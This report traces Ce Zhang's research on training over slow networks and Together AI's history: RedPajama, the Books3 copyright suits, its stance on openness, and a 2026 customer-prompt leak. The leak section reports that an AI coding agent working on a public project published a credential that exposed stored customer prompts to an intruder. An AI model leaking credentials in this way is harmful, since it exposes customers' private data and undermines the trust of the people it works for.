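For the simulated networks, the researchers measured the delays and speeds between Amazon data centers and slowed the links between their GPUs to match. In the worldwide setting, their system was 4.8 times faster than Megatron and 3.6 times faster (3.8 in the paper's introduction) than DeepSpeed, the leading training systems of the time. In the other four Amazon settings, it was 1.2 to 2.5 times faster. It was only 1.7 to 3.5 times slower worldwide than Megatron and DeepSpeed were in a single data center, although some of its links were 100 times slower.

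Megatron has no comparable scheduler, so the team assigned Megatron's work to the machines at random. The team's system ran up to 2.7 times slower with random placement, which suggests the scheduler accounts for more than half of the 4.8-fold gain. Most of the rest probably comes from sending data while the GPUs are computing.

The FluidStack run is the best evidence that the approach works outside a simulation. It used 32 GPUs and models with up to 13 billion parameters, and reached 26–30% of the chips' theoretical peak speed. But it joined only two sites, over links much faster than those in the worldwide test. Yuan and colleagues also assumed that all GPUs are the same type and never drop out, which is unrealistic for volunteers' machines, and they did not train any model to completion.

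Researchers elsewhere have since cut traffic further by exchanging data less often. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents. Training over ordinary internet connections is therefore practical at that size, but the leading models of 2026 are far larger.

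### The people

Zhang, Percy Liang and Christopher Ré, three of Together AI's four founders, co-wrote the 2022 scheduling paper, and the company supplied the computing. The acknowledgments also list Zhang's ERC project, TRIDENT. Binhang Yuan and Yongjun He of ETH are joint first authors of the scheduling paper. Yuan is also a joint first author of the compression paper, with Jue Wang and Luka Rimanic.

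Bojan Karlaš led DataScope, and David Dao worked on it, the 2019 valuation papers and the 2021 Ease.ML. The lab relied heavily on outside partners. Ruoxi Jia, the first author of both valuation papers, was at Berkeley. Xiangru Lian and Ji Liu, who worked on averaging with neighbors, were at the University of Rochester. Wentao Wu of Microsoft Research was a co-author on ease.ml from the start.

The papers record only a few of the co-authors' later moves. Tian Li, the first author of the 2017 ease.ml paper, was at Carnegie Mellon by January 2021. Rimanic left for Google, according to a footnote in the compression paper, and Jia was at Virginia Tech by 2023. Any of them may have moved since.

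## Together AI: open data, a cloud of many data centers, and his case for openness

Zhang, Percy Liang and Christopher Ré were starting a company while they worked on the 2022 paper about scheduling training over slow networks. Their fourth founder was Vipul Ved Prakash, an entrepreneur who had just left Apple. Zhang and Prakash told the story in an early 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *Cloud Intelligence at the speed of 5000 tok/s*.

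### The first plan

Prakash and Ré had been discussing how to make models cheaper to build. Prakash thought that data gave the big AI labs little protection, since they trained on parts of the public web, and that the real barrier was the cost of computing. Ré introduced him to Zhang, and Prakash says he knew within five minutes that they were starting a company. Their early idea was to build models with GPUs scattered around the internet. This could work only if the machines exchanged far less data, and Zhang had been studying how to do that for years.

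Zhang traces the idea back through about ten years of work with Ré, first on statistical models like the ones in DeepDive and later on neural networks. He sees the same problem in all of it: "It's always about data movement". Machines on a network lose time sending each other gradients, and a single chip loses time moving numbers between its slower and faster memory.

Prakash had written Vipul's Razor, an open-source spam filter that pooled reports from its users, and founded the company Cloudmark around it. At Apple he worked on deep learning, and his team wrote a question-answering system in a week that performed far better than a complicated older one. Liang contributed research on language models and their data, including DSIR, a method for selecting training text that resembles the text a user cares about. He and Ré remained professors at Stanford.

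Together AI's *The Frontier is Open* (2025) adds Tri Dao, the company's chief scientist, as a fifth founder. Dao is best known for FlashAttention, which speeds up language models by reducing memory traffic inside a chip.

Together tested the first plan with GPT-JT, a 6-billion-parameter model it released in November 2022. It took GPT-J, an open model from the research collective EleutherAI, and trained it further on machines connected by 1-gigabit-per-second links. Together reported that GPT-JT matched or beat many much larger models at classifying text. This is good evidence that a model trained over slow links can still perform well, but GPT-J was already trained, and training a model from scratch takes far more computation.

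### A cloud that hides its data centers

By early 2024 the company had partly moved away from scattered GPUs. Prakash told Latent Space that it had 7,000 to 8,000 GPUs, mostly Nvidia A100s and H100s, the chips leading labs were using at the time. They were in data centers around the world, outside the big cloud companies. Research institutions also helped, and Zhang mentions Hessian AI, a German institute that was sharing its GPU cluster with researchers. According to Together AI, it was operating in more than a dozen data centers by June 2025.

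Zhang calls this a disaggregated cloud. He concedes that most clouds are spread over many sites, but Amazon's cloud customers know which region their machines are in. Together wants one dependable layer of software to hide the machines' location and the differences in hardware and reliability between sites. This applies the declarative idea behind DeepDive and ease.ml to hardware.

The hosts asked why he never used the word "federated". He said he hadn't avoided it on purpose, but that people now use the term in so many ways that it has lost its precise meaning. Google introduced federated learning to train a shared model on many people's phones without their data leaving the phones. Together's cloud works differently, because customers send their data to its servers.

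A disaggregated cloud is also easier to build than the system the founders first had in mind, because each job can run at a single site, whether it is answering a user's question or training a customer's model on a rented cluster. The company's growth therefore does not show that training one model across distant sites is cheaper than training it in one place.

Prakash had expected customers of the early platform to train a model once and then run it, but they kept training new versions, and training was still the larger part of the business. The five most popular models on the inference service were probably all open models that customers had adapted to their own data.

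Zhang thinks the next tenfold gain in inference speed will come from improving algorithms, model designs and systems together, because work on any one of them soon brings diminishing returns. This is one reason the company studied alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer compares every word with the words before it, so long texts require a lot of computation. State-space models instead carry forward a compact summary of the text so far.

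Together worked on two such projects. The aim of StripedHyena, a hybrid that keeps some transformer layers, was to match Mistral, a strong open transformer of the time. The team scaled Mamba up to 3 billion parameters to see how far a pure state-space design could go. Zhang preferred to work up from small models to large ones before committing heavily to either design, studying at each size how data and hardware affect the result, as researchers had done with transformers.

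### RedPajama

Meta's language model Llama, released in early 2023, gave many people hope that open models could be good. Meta described the training data in some detail but did not publish it. In April 2023 Together and several partners released RedPajama, an attempt to rebuild that data from the description. Zhang calls it a "best effort reproduction" and says the team released it so that everyone could learn from its mistakes.

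RedPajama contained about 1.2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zhang credits two earlier datasets, the Pile from EleutherAI and C4 from Google, as inspirations, and does not claim that RedPajama was the first of its kind. He was pleased that others built on it. The chip company Cerebras, for example, removed duplicates to make a smaller version called SlimPajama. Together also trained its own RedPajama-INCITE models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

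Version 2 followed later in 2023, with 30 trillion tokens of web text and about 40 quality signals, measurements the team had computed in advance for the documents. Zhang reasoned that nobody can choose the right filter before knowing what a model is for. Users could set their own limits on the signals and cut the collection to perhaps one or two trillion tokens. A developer who wants formal prose might keep only pages where nearly every line ends in a punctuation mark, while someone building a chatbot might drop that rule. According to Zhang, a user could approximate C4's filter in about 20 lines of code.

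In the abstract of his talk *Building an Ecosystem for Open Foundation Models, Together*, Zhang describes this as a "modular perspective on data quality". Quality signals are a more modest tool than the Shapley values he worked on in Zurich, because they only describe a document and do not estimate its effect on accuracy. Users still have to experiment to find which limits produce a better model.

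### The book data and the lawsuits

Llama's recipe included Books3, a collection of books copied from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. RedPajama's first version therefore included it too. Four authors, Darius H. James, Josie Brown, Katia Lief and Jacinda Townsend Gides, are suing the company over this in federal court in San Francisco. They filed their *First Amended Complaint* (2026) on April 20. Zhang is not a defendant.

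The authors allege that Together downloaded pirated copies of their books, stored them, removed near duplicates and published the result for others to train on. They count more than 190,000 downloads of RedPajama between April and October 2023 and accuse the company of contributing to infringement by the people who downloaded it. They want to represent all owners of registered US copyrights whose works are in the dataset.

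The plaintiffs have strong evidence that RedPajama contained Books3. They cite an archived April 2023 page from Together's account on Hugging Face, a data-sharing site, which listed Books3 as a source. In its launch announcement, Together had described this part of the data as "a corpus of open books". The plaintiffs have less support for their claim that the company also uses RedPajama to train custom models for customers. They make that claim "on information and belief", the legal phrase for something plaintiffs believe but do not know firsthand. The court does not appear to have ruled on whether any of this was unlawful.

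Together does not seem to have answered the allegations in public, apart from a notice on the Hugging Face page that Books3 is no longer part of RedPajama because of "reported" copyright infringement. Removing the books stops new downloads but does not affect copies people already have.

RedPajama has also come up in lawsuits against companies that used it:

| Defendant | Role of RedPajama |
|---|---|
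| Apple | Two authors, Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson, cite it as a source of pirated books |
| Snowflake | James alleges that the company trained language models on it |
| Databricks and Nvidia | The authors suing Together cite existing cases against both as examples of its use |

*Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) dates the Apple suit to September 5, 2025. *Book author Darius James goes on offensive v shadow libraries* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) covers the Snowflake suit.

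The Apple case shows a legal risk of being open about data. According to 9to5Mac, the accusation is based on Apple's own paper, which names RedPajama as one of the training datasets for its open model OpenELM. A company that had kept its sources secret would have been harder to sue. If courts side with the authors, developers will have a reason to disclose less, which would work against RedPajama's purpose.

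### What Zhang thinks should be open

Zhang distinguishes between ideas and software. "I think all the ideas should be open," he told Latent Space, because publishing attracts good researchers and moves the field forward, and because the company depends on other people building things with open models. But he accepts that Together keeps some of its software closed. He said this software was deeply embedded in Together's systems and useful only to someone building a disaggregated cloud, and that the team was too busy building it to release it, though it might become open later.

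Prakash gave a more commercial reason in the same conversation. The company's inference software combined about 50 techniques, some of them public, such as FlashAttention. He was in no hurry to release the complete package because it gave Together a "competitive advantage" and good open alternatives already existed. His explanation is more convincing than Zhang's. Rivals could benefit from the software too, and being busy does not explain why a company would hold back code it considers an advantage.

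The closed software still seems to matter to the business. In July 2026 Deutscher described ATLAS, the engine behind the platform, as custom software. It uses speculative decoding, in which a small model quickly drafts an answer and the main model checks and corrects it. The small model normally stays fixed and can become less accurate as users' requests change, so ATLAS keeps adapting it. The company claims this speeds up some workloads by 400%.

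So the claim to openness holds for much of the research and for the models that customers run, but only partly for the software that runs them. Because the models are open, customers depend less on Together. A developer who has adapted an open model can take the weights to another provider, which a customer of a closed model usually can't do, and would lose only whatever speed or price advantage Together's software gives.

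*The Frontier is Open*, written by a product executive rather than Zhang, bases the company's case for open models on this freedom to move and on lower costs. It also argues that open research will eventually produce better models because no single lab employs most of the world's talented people. In June 2025 the executive acknowledged that closed models were still ahead in reasoning and in handling images and sound, but expected the gap to close.

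Zhang is less confident about data than Prakash was when they founded the company. He does not think the world is running out of training data, because many organizations hold enough to train very good models. But most of it is private, and he thinks open models need some way to access data beyond the internet. When one of the hosts suggests books, he adds transcripts, video and audio. But he also says "maybe they shouldn't be open", and that the community has to find a balance. If he is right, data could become a barrier for open models after all.

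He does not say how to strike that balance. Prakash suggests a marketplace that would give creators a reason to supply their work. The interview took place after complaints about Books3 had begun, but neither of them discussed RedPajama's books.

Together criticized a benchmark of inference providers published by Anyscale, a competitor. Zhang praised Anyscale's effort and said that Together used Anyscale's testing software in some of its own work. He worried about what would happen once a benchmark became a standard and companies tuned their products to it. In his view, a good benchmark should reward companies for improvements that benefit users, rather than for marketing or technical work that makes no difference.

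That means measuring more than speed. A provider can answer faster by storing a model's parameters with less precision, which may make the answers worse. Zhang wants a transparent procedure that also checks quality, reliability, capacity and the longest delays users experience. He wants to follow the example of TPC, the set of benchmarks that database companies agreed on decades ago. Together had an interest in the matter because Anyscale had ranked it, but this is a reasonable standard for any provider.

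At the end of the interview, the hosts asked both founders about the most interesting unsolved question in AI, or what they would work on if they were not building Together. Zhang said he would be a professor, and talked about connected devices and compressing communication even further for satellite links. Prakash talked about the future of advanced AI. He complained of a "doomerism" that draws on science fiction and wanted experts to offer a more positive or realistic picture. Zhang took no position in the interview on the dangers of AI or on regulation, so he may not share Prakash's view.

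### Money, research and a leak in 2026

Around the time that interview came out, Salesforce led an investment of about $100 million that valued Together at $1 billion. Aramco Ventures led the $800 million round of July 2026, which valued the company at $8.3 billion. Nvidia, whose chips the platform runs on, was again among the investors.

Zhang also continued to co-author research, including two MLSys papers in May 2026 that address the same costs the founders set out to reduce.

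On November 21, 2026, the company disclosed that an outsider had downloaded some of its customers' prompts, the text they send to a model. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) describes them as a subset of the prompts sent in June and July to its serverless inference service, which lets developers use a model without renting particular machines.

Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, summarizes the company's account. Together had collected samples of customer prompts for software testing and stored them in a private online repository. The prompts came mainly from four days between June 24 and July 14 and had been sent to three models: MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. An AI coding agent working on one of the company's public software projects then published a credential that gave access to the repository. Automated scanning caught the mistake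 and Together reversed it, but someone had already copied and used the credential.

The intruder searched the prompts for passwords and keys to other services and tried them. Five of those they tried were decoys that the security company Dragos had planted in an experiment. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published two days before Together's disclosure, describes the experiment. Dragos had sent about two million prompts to AI services, each with a unique web address and fake keys to an empty cloud account. If anyone used a key, Dragos could tell which prompt it came from.

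Dragos found signs of breaches at three or more providers but did not name them, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The five decoys make it likely that Together was one of these providers. After the study, OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many inference providers, dropped three providers without naming them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) links to Together's notice in a list of providers' security announcements, but that does not mean Together was one of the three dropped.

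Together said it believed the intruder had since deleted the samples, and that it had no reason to think they had spread further. It was still checking whether they contained personal information or working credentials. Prakash apologized. The company hired outside investigators and began checking all proposed code changes for credentials. It also switched to credentials that expire quickly or give access to less, and changed its rules for using coding agents. New accounts now have zero data retention by default, which means the company does not routinely keep prompts and answers.

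That last change matters most for customers, because an outsider cannot steal prompts that the company never stored. Existing customers with sensitive data have to check the setting themselves. They can also avoid the risk of a leak at a provider by running an open model on their own computers, which is rarely possible with a closed model. But Dragos thinks this makes sense for most teams only when the work is especially sensitive, and the cheapest complete machine on its list costs $6,950.
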